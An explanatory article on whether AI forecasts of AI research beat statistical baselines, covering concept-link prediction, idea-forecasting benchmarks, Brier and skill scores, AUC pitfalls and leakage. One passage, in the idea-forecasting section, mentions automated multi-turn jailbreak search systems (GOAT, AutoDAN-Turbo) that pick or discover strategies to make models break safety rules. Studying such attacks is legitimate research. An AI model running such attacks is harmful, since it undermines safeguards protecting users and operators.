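# Using AI to forecast AI research: do machine predictions beat statistical baselines?

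## What is forecast, and what counts as a statistical baseline

AI forecasting of AI research uses machine-learning systems to predict which topics researchers will take up, which experiments will work, when particular advances will arrive and how capable future AI systems will be. Some of these forecasting systems learn from tables of numbers, such as counts of papers on each topic. Others are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Laboratories want these forecasts because experiments are expensive and many promising ideas fail when tried. Funders and governments want to know what to prepare for.

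Accuracy alone is a poor test of such a forecast, because a prediction can be accurate and still have little value. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Evaluators therefore check whether a forecast beats a statistical baseline, a simple rule that anyone could apply without understanding the case. The result depends on what is being forecast, which rule is used and how far ahead the forecast is made.

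### The targets

One kind of forecast treats a research field as a network. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) extracted more than 64,000 concepts from AI papers and linked two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both. The forecaster ranks unlinked pairs by how likely they are to become linked within one, three or five years. A program can easily check whether a link has formed, but a link shows only that a title or abstract mentioned both concepts.

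Research ideas written out in words are a more detailed target. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, give a language model a topic's papers up to a certain date and ask for five ideas, each naming a problem and an approach. A second language model compares the ideas with papers from roughly the next four months and judges whether any paper carries out one of them. Nobody can list all the right answers in advance, and a vague idea may match many papers.

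Other forecasts concern a particular advance and its date. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents CUSP, a test that turns published findings from eight scientific disciplines into four types of question. A model may have to say whether the advance will happen by a given month, pick the technical route that leads to it, propose its own method, or predict the month the result will appear.

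A narrower task is forecasting experimental results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), the forecaster reads descriptions of two competing methods and predicts which will score higher on a set of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses the same format, with pairs drawn from public leaderboards. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use a forecaster that predicts numbers instead of choosing between methods. It sees the first fifth of a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, and predicts the rest of the run's curve.

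Finally, some forecasts concern capability levels, such as next year's best score on a benchmark or the year in which AI can do most economically valuable work. The benchmark score is easy to define, but the second milestone is much harder. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace part of the disagreement among forecasters to definitions, since some consider what a system can do and others how far it has spread through the economy.

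### How a machine produces a forecast

A language-model forecaster works from text. In the simplest setup, used by Li, Li and Cong (2026) in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, the model receives only a yes/no question from a prediction market and returns a probability. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), the prompt also includes background and summaries of news articles, and the model returns a short answer with the probability that it is right. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt with instructions to start from the historical frequency of similar events, adjust for the case at hand and reply in the form "Forecast: X%". A program then extracts the probability from the reply. It may also submit the question several times, or to several models, and average the answers.

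Forecasts of quantities work the same way. Zhao and colleagues ask the model for three values at each of eight future points on a training curve: a median, a low value that the true value should fall below one time in ten, and a high value that it should exceed one time in ten. The model writes these numbers as it writes any other text.

To train a model on numerical features, researchers first decide what to measure. For a pair of concepts, they might count how many other concepts each one already links to, how many of those neighbours the two share, and how fast the counts have grown. They compute these features for an earlier year whose later outcomes are on record, fit a function that turns the features into a score or a probability, and then apply it to present data. Such a model needs many past cases of the same kind and can use only the features it is given. A language model can attempt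 a question with no close precedent and can take a method's description or code as input. But nobody can list exactly what it learned in training, so when the test questions come from the past, its training data may already contain the answers.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) divides forecasting into time-series forecasting, which continues a sequence of measurements, and judgmental forecasting, which covers questions such as who will win an election. Language models made it possible for machines to do judgmental forecasting. Predicting a training curve or a benchmark record is time-series forecasting, for which statisticians had serviceable methods long before language models existed.

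### The baselines

Much of the vocabulary for evaluating forecasts comes from meteorology. EUMeTrain's teaching page *Skill Scores* describes the usual baseline as a forecast that requires no effort or knowledge from the forecaster. The baseline and the forecast being tested must be scored on the same data. Four such baselines matter for AI research.

A persistence forecast repeats the last observed value. If a model's training loss, a measure of its error on the data it is learning from, is 2.5 after a fifth of the run, the persistence forecast for the end of the run is also 2.5.

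A base rate is the frequency with which events of a given kind have happened before. Calculating one requires deciding which past events count as the same kind, and over what period. The period matters because an advance with a 10% chance of arriving in any one year has about a 41% chance of arriving within five. When a test accepts only yes or no, the base rate is reduced to a cruder rule of always giving the more common answer, such as the "always No" baseline that Wu and colleagues use.

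Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past values and extends it to predict future ones. It is a family of rules, because the analyst chooses the shape of the curve, the period of past data and the scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, point out that a straight line on one accuracy scale is curved on another, so the date at which a fitted line reaches a given level depends on the scale.

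Most-popular-item rules predict more of whatever is already common. Krenn and colleagues include one that network scientists call preferential attachment, which ranks pairs of concepts by the sum of the two concepts' link counts. Any pair that contains "neural network" therefore ranks near the top, whatever the other concept is. A related rule ranks pairs by how many neighbours the two concepts share.

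| Target | Form of the forecast | Baseline that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Links between concepts | A ranking of pairs | Most-popular-item rules |
| Ideas and papers | A short list of written ideas | The topic's busiest recent themes, restated as ideas |
| Dated advances | A probability, or a month | Base rate; for a month, the usual delay in similar cases |
| Results: which method wins | A choice between two | A coin toss, or a rule such as "pick the newer method" |
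| Results: a training curve | A series of numbers | Persistence, or a curve fitted to the early part |
| Capability levels | A score, or a date | Persistence at short range, trend extrapolation beyond it |

When the task is to predict which of two methods will perform better, random guessing is right half the time. Always picking the newer one might do better without any insight into either method, because leaderboard records tend to rise. When the forecasts are written ideas, the same judge has to score both the baseline and the forecasts, because restating a popular theme could produce many matches.

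A weighted average of the base rate (which meteorologists call "climatology") and persistence is more accurate than either alone, according to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*. But that result has had little effect on how meteorologists choose their baselines.

### Scoring a probability

For yes/no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities *p* and the outcomes *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

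$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the error means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating their honest probability. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)² and is lowest only when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, is not strictly proper because it gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same credit.

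The same formula gives the score of a base-rate forecaster. Suppose that 30% of the events in some set happen. Someone who always says 0.3 pays 0.49 on the 30% that happen and 0.09 on the 70% that do not, an average of 0.21. Now let a second forecaster, who can tell likely events from unlikely ones to some extent, score 0.18. The skill score, in the form that Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, give, compares the two:

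$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's score}}{\text{baseline's score}} = 1 - \frac{0.18}{0.21} \approx 0.14$$

The forecaster's error is about a seventh lower than the baseline's. A skill of 0 means no improvement over the baseline, 1 means perfect forecasts, and a negative value means the baseline did better.

Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. Calibration is desirable, but it is easy to achieve without knowing anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave in which one of a hundred cardinals becomes pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual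 pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% candidates succeeded, but her forecast is clearly more useful. Her Brier score is also better, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the uniform forecast, which gives her a skill of 0.14.

A formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows how both can be true. The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution (sorting events into groups that differ in frequency), plus *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. A constant base-rate forecast has no miscalibration and no resolution, so a forecaster needs more resolution than miscalibration to beat it. Good calibration alone can at most tie it.

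Other targets need different measures. Zhao and colleagues still use the skill score but compute it from the average absolute error on a training curve, with persistence as the baseline. For ranked pairs, Krenn and colleagues report the probability that a randomly chosen pair that became linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Some leaderboards convert the Brier score to the Brier Index of Kučinskas and colleagues, which is 100% × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecast scores 100% and a constant forecast of one half scores 50%.

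### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

The choice of baseline can affect the skill score more than the quality of the forecasts does. The forecaster above, with a score of 0.18, has a skill of 0.28 against a constant forecast of 50%, twice the earlier figure for the same predictions. The effect is larger when events are rare. If 5% of events happen, a constant forecast of 5% scores 0.0475, which gives it a skill of 0.81 against the 50% baseline even though it assigns every event the same probability.

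A base rate can also be too weak a baseline if it pools unlike questions. If 10% of events happen in one category and 90% happen in another of equal size, the pooled base rate is 50%, which scores 0.25. A forecaster who knows only the two category rates scores 0.09, a skill of 0.64, even without distinguishing between questions in the same category. Hamill and Juras (2006) discuss this problem in weather forecasting. Using a separate base rate for each category fixes it. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest more generally that a forecast should beat the best score any unskilled forecast could get.

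Taken literally, though, that standard relies on hindsight. The prediction-market test by Li, Li and Cong uses as its baseline the share of "yes" outcomes among the questions it scores, which no one knew while those questions were open. In the worked example, suppose that earlier records had pointed to 20% instead of the 30% that came true. A constant forecast of 0.2 would have scored 0.22, and the forecaster's skill against that rule would be 0.18, compared with 0.14 against the hindsight rate. The hindsight rate is always the best possible constant forecast. Beating it is therefore a hard test, and a forecaster who fails may still have done better than any rule available at the time. A trend line raises the same problem if the analyst picks its shape after seeing where the data went.

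### Cutoffs, horizons and backtests

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and learning the outcome. A persistence baseline usually becomes less accurate as the horizon grows, and a base rate has to refer to a period as long as the horizon.

Waiting for outcomes can take months or years, so researchers often run a backtest, in which they ask about past events and show the forecaster only what people knew at an earlier date. To backtest a language model, they choose events that happened after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data should end. Leakage occurs when information about the outcome still reaches the forecaster, for instance through a web page that was updated after its printed date. It can make the forecaster seem better at predicting the future than it is. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, instead asks about events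 whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, says the questions therefore cannot already be in a model's training data. A forecast can still affect the outcome it predicts, which is called reflexivity. For example, a laboratory might drop a project because a model predicted it would fail.

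## Predicting which research concepts will be combined next

The oldest form of this forecasting predicts new links in a network of concepts. Researchers first built such networks in biochemistry, linking biomolecules mentioned in the same paper. Mario Krenn and Anton Zeilinger turned the approach into a prediction task in 2020, using more than 6,000 concepts from quantum physics. Krenn and colleagues then extended it to AI research in a benchmark called Science4Cast, released as a preprint in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023.

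### From papers to a ranked list

A program extracts concepts, which are recurring technical phrases such as "neural network" or "image processing", from titles and abstracts. It links concepts that appear together in a paper and dates each link by when the paper was published. The researcher then picks a cut-off year and hides all later papers. The forecaster ranks the pairs that are still unlinked by how likely they are to be linked later, and the researcher checks the ranking against the hidden papers.

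Training uses the same procedure at an earlier date. In *Predicting Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence with Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, Lu (2022) trained a model on links that formed between 2011 and 2014, checked it on links from 2014 to 2017, and predicted those from 2017 to 2020.

Two rules for ranking pairs need no training at all. Common neighbours counts the neighbours that two concepts share. Preferential attachment usually multiplies their link counts, but the product is zero whenever one concept has no links yet, so the Science4Cast version adds them:

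$$s_{\text{CN}}(u,v)=|\Gamma(u)\cap\Gamma(v)| \qquad\qquad s_{\text{PA}}(u,v)=k_u+k_v$$

Here Γ(*u*) is the set of concepts linked to *u*, and *k*ᵤ is the number of links *u* has.

Suppose that by 2017 papers have linked "neural network" to "attention", "translation" and "decision tree", and "attention" to "translation". "Neural network" then has 3 links, "attention" and "translation" have 2 each, "decision tree" has 1, and "protein folding", which is also on the list of concepts, has none. Six pairs remain unlinked, and two of them gain a link by 2020.

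| Unlinked pair in 2017 | Common neighbours | Sum of link counts | Linked by 2020? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, decision tree | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Neural network, protein folding | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Translation, decision tree | 1 | 3 | No |
| Attention, protein folding | 0 | 2 | No |
| Translation, protein folding | 0 | 2 | No |
| Decision tree, protein folding | 0 | 1 | No |

The usual score is AUC, the chance that a random true link ranks above a random non-link, with ties counting as half. AUC stands for the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of true links found against the share of non-links passed at each point down the ranking. Two true links and four non-links make eight comparisons. The sum of link counts gets six right and ties on two, for an AUC of 7/8, or 0.875. Common neighbours gets three right, ties on four and gets one wrong,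 for an AUC of 0.625. It does worse because protein folding shares no neighbours with any other concept, so every pair that includes it scores zero.

### The Science4Cast benchmark

Krenn and colleagues used a keyword-extraction algorithm and some cleaning to get 64,719 concepts from 143,000 papers posted between 1992 and 2020 in four AI and machine-learning categories of the preprint server arXiv. These concepts are joined by 17.9 million distinct links, and the average concept is linked to about 553 others. "Neural network" has 466,319 links, which must include repeats because there are fewer concepts than that. The ten most connected concepts also include phrases such as "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale", which are hardly research topics. A new link between "experimental result" and some recent method is easy to predict and of little interest.

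The benchmark varies the task in three ways. The horizon is one, three or five years, ending in 2021. Each concept must have at least 0, 5 or 25 links at the start. A hit requires at least one paper, or at least three, mentioning both concepts. In each version the forecaster ranks ten million unlinked pairs.

Krenn and colleagues compare ten methods. Five feed hand-designed network features to a trained model. Two others, preferential attachment and common neighbours, use only a formula. The remaining three are end-to-end, meaning that they use no hand-designed features. In these, a program converts each concept's position in the network into a list of numbers, and a neural network learns from those lists. One of the three uses a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

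Methods that combined curated features with machine learning scored highest, with AUCs of up to 0.93 when a pair of concepts needed only one shared paper to count as a hit. The end-to-end methods did worst on the main task, which surprised Krenn and colleagues. When a hit required three shared papers, AUCs passed 0.995, but they don't explain why. One likely reason is that pairs with no shared papers rarely reach three within a few years unless both concepts are heavily studied, so the pairs that do are easy to tell from random ones.

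Several of the methods came from a 2021 competition, which used the three-year horizon and a test set of one million pairs. The organisers hid the names of the concepts, so entrants could use only the network's structure and dates.

| Competition method | Information used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Lu, first place | Popularity, its recent growth and shared neighbours, in two blended models | 0.928 |
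| Team Hash Brown, second place | Popularity, its growth and two similarity measures, in a small neural network | 0.927 |
| Statistical entry, fourth place | Link counts and shared neighbours, weighted by the age of links | 0.919 |
| The same entry without weighting by age | Link counts and shared neighbours | 0.914 |
| Preferential attachment | Sum of link counts | 0.897 |
| Organisers' neural network | 15 features | 0.879 |
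| Graph neural network | A sample of each pair's immediate surroundings | 0.877 |
| Adamic–Adar | Shared neighbours, with rarer ones counting for more | 0.871 |

Lu's winning entry measured each concept's popularity by its number of neighbours and by PageRank, which gives more weight to links to well-connected concepts. For each pair it added the Jaccard index, the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of concepts linked to either one. It also included the values from one, two and three years earlier, so a model could detect growth. The most useful feature was the number of neighbours a concept had gained in the previous two years.

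Lu trained two models on these features. One used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The other was a graph neural network, which passes information between linked concepts. On the validation years, boosting scored 0.90293 after five minutes of training, and the network scored 0.90298 after 97 minutes. Blending the two raised the score to 0.90315. The choice of learning method therefore mattered very little once both had the same features.

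Moutinho, Coutinho and Buffoni (2022), in *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts*, describe the statistical entry that came fourth in the competition. They observed that new links went mainly to popular concepts and built their method around that. Adding the link counts of the two concepts in a pair, which requires no training, beat the organisers' neural network. Including shared neighbours and giving extra weight to the oldest and newest links brought the score to 0.919, although they chose the final weights partly by trying values on the competition's test pairs.

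The winning machine-learning entry, by Lu, beat these rules. One minus a method's AUC is the share of comparisons it gets wrong, and the skill score is the fraction by which a method reduces that share relative to a baseline. At a three-year horizon, Lu's entry made 30% fewer errors than the simplest rule, the sum of link counts (a skill of 0.30), and 12% fewer than the tuned statistical entry (0.12).

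### What a high AUC leaves out

An AUC of 0.93 means that, given one true link and one non-link, the model ranks the true link higher 93% of the time. A researcher using the full ranking sees far more non-links than links, so many of the top-ranked pairs can still be non-links. By Lu's count, only 0.178% of the 2.09 billion unlinked pairs in the AI network gained a link between 2014 and 2017.

In *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models*, Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues (2025) tested models on two million pairs of materials science concepts, 307 of which gained a link between 2020 and 2022. Their best model had an AUC of 0.943, but at its default threshold only 253 of the roughly 165,000 pairs it flagged gained a link, or one in 654. Random picks would have been right about once in 6,500, so the model improved the odds tenfold, but its list was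 still too long to read in full. Marwitz and colleagues did not tune the threshold because they mainly wanted to rank pairs, and they preferred long lists to missed ideas.

Average precision measures the top of the list better than AUC does. It is the average, across all true links, of the share of correct pairs among those ranked at or above each link. A random ranking scores about the base rate. *Time-Aligned Evolving Concept Graphs for Scientific Relation Forecasting* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for computer-vision papers up to June 2026. It predicts which pairs of concepts will gain a specific relation, such as one method using or replacing another, within a year. Its model has an AUC of 0.972 and an average precision of 0.0058. This average precision is about 3,000 times the base rate of 1.9 in a million, but it still means that fewer than one pair in a hundred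 is correct on this average. The best competing model had an average precision of 0.0034. Each average precision is a mean of three training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0016, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

Popularity inflates the AUC in another way. A concept with a hundred links appears in a hundred linked pairs, so a random sample of true links is full of popular concepts, while a random sample of non-links contains mostly obscure ones. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (2024) examines this problem across 90 networks of many kinds. A score that used only link counts averaged an AUC of 0.83 in that study and ranked thirteenth of 26 methods, according to the summary in *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026).

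The remedy is to compare true links with non-links between equally popular items. In *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026), this matching lowers the AUC of preferential attachment from 0.976 to 0.550, barely above guessing. The drop could be smaller for research concepts than for web pages. But Science4Cast drew its test pairs at random, so every score in the table above partly reflects how easy it is to tell popular concepts from obscure ones.

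Scores also depend on the mix of test pairs. *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (Andrades and Ñanculef, 2022) compared a graph neural network with a version of the organisers' baseline on two test sets. The network scored 0.805 to the baseline's 0.732 on pairs from 2014, about 80% of which included a concept with no links. On the competition's pairs from 2017, where only about a third included such a concept, the network scored 0.877 and the baseline 0.879. The baseline scored almost 0.15 higher on the second set, a difference several times the gap between first place in the competition and preferential attachment.

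Including concepts with no links also leaks a little information about the future. Krenn and colleagues drew their list of concepts from papers published up to 2020, so a concept without links in 2017 is usually on the list because later papers mentioned it, which no forecaster in 2017 could have known. In the journal version, they judged the effect negligible. The versions of the benchmark that require at least 5 or 25 links exclude such concepts, which removes most of the problem.

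The links that are easiest to predict join concepts that are already close. In the materials-science test, 290 of the 307 new links joined concepts that were already linked to the same third concept. A model based on hand-designed features found 73% of these 290 links, but only one of the 17 that joined more distant concepts. *FOS* (2025), a benchmark of links between research fields, partly isolates the harder cases by separating pairs of fields linked for the first time from pairs that had been linked before.

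### Forecasting which combinations will be cited

A new link between concepts may come from a paper that nobody reads, so Gu and Krenn (2024) added citation data in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*. They used 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics, with links from 21 million papers. For each unlinked pair, they computed 41 network features and 100 citation features. A neural network used these features to predict whether papers combining the two concepts would receive at least a given number of citations within three years.

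The model was trained on data from 2016 to 2019 and tested on ten million concept pairs from 2019 to 2022. With a threshold of 100 citations, the AUC was 0.948, and most of the other tests were also above 0.9. The closest equivalent to a simple baseline was a set of networks that each received only one feature. The best of these used a measure of shared neighbours and reached 0.888. Combining all 141 features roughly halved the remaining errors.

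Most of that success comes from predicting whether a link will form, since a pair that no paper combines cannot collect citations. To test impact separately, Gu and Krenn took only the pairs that did become linked and predicted whether each would receive at most five citations or at least 100. The AUC fell to about 0.67 on the later years. Even this test left out pairs with 6 to 99 citations, which would be harder to classify. The features carry some information about impact, but far less than the headline score suggests.

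The model's top prediction among about 694 million concept pairs not yet linked in January 2023 was "renewable energy" with "cancer cell". Both concepts are popular but have little obvious connection, and Gu and Krenn call the pairing a very high-risk bet. The model's scores also declined as the forecast period grew.

In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) use network features without citation data to predict links between concepts in quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants. They report AUCs between 0.954 and 0.967 at horizons of one to five years and present this as an improvement on earlier models, which scored roughly 0.90. But the earlier models were tested on different networks and concept pairs, so the comparison cannot establish an improvement. The most influential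 features were Adamic–Adar and products of link counts, which closely resemble the rules that Moutinho and colleagues had used without any training.

### Adding language models

Network features don't capture what the concepts mean. *Bridging AI and Science* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model's knowledge from its training text improves predictions. The study used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract the scientific problem and the AI method from papers in leading journals and AI conferences. Grouping similar descriptions produced 390 clusters of problems and 355 clusters of methods, linked by about 7,500 papers that applied a method to a problem. Forecasters received the links up to 2022 and had to predict which methods papers in 2023 and 2024 would apply to each problem, or which problems they would apply each method to.

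Two of the forecasters were conventional. The Katz index counts the paths between two items in the network and gives longer paths less weight. Node2vec takes random walks through the network and assigns similar lists of numbers to items that appear in the same walks. The other two used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. In the cluster version, the prompt listed the existing links of a problem or method. In the paper version, the prompt contained the description from an individual paper and similar earlier papers. GPT-4o then wrote suggestions, which a program matched to clusters.

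| Task and forecaster | Precision, first guess | Precision, top ten | Recall, top ten | F1, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Methods for a problem** | | | | |
| Katz index | 0.115 | 0.076 | 0.104 | 0.088 |
| Node2vec | 0.198 | 0.129 | 0.197 | 0.156 |
| GPT-4o, clusters | 0.352 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4o, papers | 0.282 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| **Problems for a method** | | | | |
| Katz index | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
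| Node2vec | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.106 |
| GPT-4o, clusters | 0.201 | 0.129 | 0.092 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4o, papers | 0.377 | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.211 |

Precision is the share of guesses that were right, recall is the share of actual links that the guesses covered, and F1 combines the two. GPT-4o's first guesses were clearly better than node2vec's, both at naming methods for a problem and at naming problems for a method. Over ten guesses, its lead almost disappeared on the first task, but the paper version still scored about twice as high as node2vec on the second.

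These results are limited evidence about predicting new combinations, because a repeated old link counts as correct. If papers before 2022 often applied neural networks to protein structure, naming that pair again is a safe guess. The natural baseline is therefore a rule that repeats each problem's most frequent past methods, but Xie and colleagues did not include one. They did count 683 previously unseen links in papers from 2023 and 2024. The paper version of GPT-4o proposed 8,276 unseen links when allowed ten guesses at a time, so at most about 8% of them can have come true in the test period.

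Leakage is also a concern because GPT-4o came out during the test period. Xie and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. The paper version did about as well as before, which is some evidence against leakage, but the cluster version did worse. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to the older model's weaker reasoning, but the result does not rule out that GPT-4o had seen some of the answers.

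Marwitz and colleagues gave language models a more limited role. One model extracted concepts from 221,000 abstracts, and a smaller one, trained on materials-science text, converted each concept's meaning into a list of numbers. A conventional neural network then made the forecasts. It had an AUC of 0.911 using only features of the concept network and 0.886 using only meanings. A graph neural network using the same network features reached 0.929, and averaging its predictions with those based on meaning raised the AUC to 0.943, so the text added information that the concept network lacked. The text helped most with distant concepts, where the version based on meaning found six of the 17 new links and the version based on network features found one, though these counts are tiny.

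Ten materials scientists also rated personalised suggestions. They found 77 of 292 interesting and 99 nonsensical or impossible to understand, and 71 had already appeared in print. A language model picked 53 combinations as the most promising, and the scientists found 24 of them interesting. The interviews included no suggestions from a simple popularity rule, so it is unclear whether the forecasting model was responsible for the good ones.

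*Bridging Concepts* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, October 2026) had language models design the forecasting method. Its system, MiroGraph, predicts which new pairs of concepts from three data-mining and information-retrieval conferences will gather at least five citations. One language model proposes features, others compute them for each pair, and another designs the final classifier. The paper measures performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The test sets contain equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

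In their most realistic test, Yoon and colleagues trained on links from 2022 and 2023 and predicted those of 2024 and 2025. MiroGraph scored 0.644, 0.633 and 0.616 on the three conferences, compared with 0.587, 0.581 and 0.611 for Gu and Krenn's method. On the third conference, its lead over the best competitor was only 0.004 and was not statistically significant. GPT-4o, given only the names of the two concepts, scored between 0.576 and 0.601, about the same overall as Gu and Krenn's method. When Yoon and colleagues also gave it the surrounding part of the network as text, its scores dropped below 0.5.

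The network's structure still contributed the most to the predictions. On one conference, removing the structural features lowered MiroGraph's score from 0.644 to 0.581, while removing the features about meaning lowered it only to 0.619. Language models have so far improved these forecasts mainly by supplying concepts, meanings and features to a trained classifier. The comparison does not include preferential attachment, so it is unknown how much of MiroGraph's score could be achieved using popularity alone.

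These forecasts predict only whether two concepts will be combined. Sun and colleagues add a little detail by predicting the type of relation, given that one forms, with an average AUC of 0.784. A forecast written as a research idea must also include what problem the combination would solve and how.

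## Predicting the ideas and papers that researchers will produce

Written ideas are harder to check than the links between concepts predicted in Science4Cast. A later paper may tackle the same problem with a somewhat different method, and someone must decide whether that counts as a match. Most tests leave this decision to a second language model, so their scores depend on how strict that model is and how vaguely the forecaster words its ideas, as well as on how well the forecaster predicts.

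### Five ideas for each topic

Li and colleagues test five-idea forecasts with IdeaForecastBench. They sorted about 43,000 machine-learning papers into 52 overlapping topics, such as reinforcement learning and medical imaging, and set twelve monthly cutoffs from July 2024 to June 2025. They paired every topic with every cutoff, which gave 624 episodes. In each episode, the forecaster draws on the topic's papers since April 2024 and ranks its five ideas.

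To score an idea, a program first retrieves the ten papers closest to it in meaning from the four-month test period. The judge then rates each of them from 0 to 3 on three scales:

- **Problem:** whether the paper addresses the same problem as the idea.
- **Method:** whether it uses a similar method.
- **Specificity:** whether it carries out what was new in the idea.

A paper matches if its problem and method ratings add up to at least 5 and its specificity rating is at least 2. Each paper can earn credit for only one idea per episode, so a model gains nothing by wording the same idea five ways to match one paper.

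One forecast with an October 2024 cutoff proposed an automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The search would plan its tactics and run over several turns of conversation. Two later papers described similar systems. The first system, GOAT, chooses among seven known attacks, and the second, AutoDAN-Turbo, discovers its own strategies. The judge rated the GOAT paper 3 for problem, 2 for method and 2 for specificity, which counted as a match. The AutoDAN-Turbo paper got the same ratings for problem and method but 1 for specificity, one point too low to match.

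Both papers appeared in October 2024, the month of the cutoff, so the research behind them was probably almost finished when the forecast was due. Much of what a forecaster predicts four months ahead is work already under way.

Li and colleagues mainly report Hit@5, the share of episodes in which at least one of the five ideas matched a paper, and Precision@5, the share of all five slots that earned credit. They compared several ways of presenting the earlier literature to the model. The simplest, Direct, supplies up to 20 recent abstracts. In another, Summary, the model condenses excerpts from up to 60 recent papers into a paragraph of about eight sentences, then forecasts from that paragraph alone.

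| Model | Hit@5, Direct | Hit@5, Summary | Precision@5, Summary | Breadth, Direct | Breadth, Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.487 | 0.756 | 0.297 | 1.08 | 3.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.571 | 0.949 | 0.528 | 3.87 | 6.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.615 | 0.954 | 0.553 | 3.48 | 6.48 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.226 | 0.532 | 0.172 | not rated | not rated |

GPT-4.1 is a 2025 OpenAI model, and the Qwen models are small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. All are far behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do. The breadth columns are explained below.

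Summary had the highest Hit@5 and Precision@5 with every model, but it also draws on more papers than Direct and uses an extra model call, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of summarising. Hit@5 is also a generous measure, because if each of five ideas independently had a 15% chance of matching, at least one would match 56% of the time. GPT-4.1's Precision@5 rose from 0.149 with Direct to 0.297 with Summary, but about 70% of its ideas still did not match.

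### Why a vague idea scores well

A vague idea can match more papers than a specific one that reflects much more insight into where the field is going. "Make language models more reliable by checking their answers" would fit dozens of papers in any four-month period, while a proposal for a particular checking method on a particular kind of medical question might fit none. The scoring procedure makes this problem worse because it compares each idea with ten papers and needs only one match. An idea would succeed about 40% of the time if each paper had an independent 5% chance of matching, and about 80% of the time if that chance were 15%.

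The specificity scale only partly corrects for this, because it measures how fully a paper carries out the idea. A paper can score high by fully carrying out an idea that had very little in it.

To measure vagueness separately, Li and colleagues had a language model rate 832 forecasts without access to any later papers. The model scored how specific each idea was about its problem, method and setting, and whether anyone could test it. The breadth figures in the table are 12 minus the total score, so higher numbers mean vaguer ideas. Later papers matched 21% of the most specific forecasts and 41% of the broadest.

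This may help explain how Qwen2.5-7B, with only seven billion parameters, outscored GPT-4.1. Its ideas were much broader with every way of presenting the literature. With Summary, an average of 1.47 of the ten papers retrieved for each Qwen2.5-7B idea passed, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4.1. Requiring the top specificity rating of 3 reduced Qwen's lead in Hit@5 only from 0.19 to 0.16, but for the reason just given, this doesn't rule out breadth as the cause. Li and colleagues conclude that they can't tell how much of the lead comes from vagueness and how much from better anticipation.

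Leakage is another possible cause. GPT-4.1 scored about the same on periods that its training data might cover (0.744) as on later ones (0.728), which suggests that memorization helped it little. Li and colleagues did not run this check on Qwen2.5.

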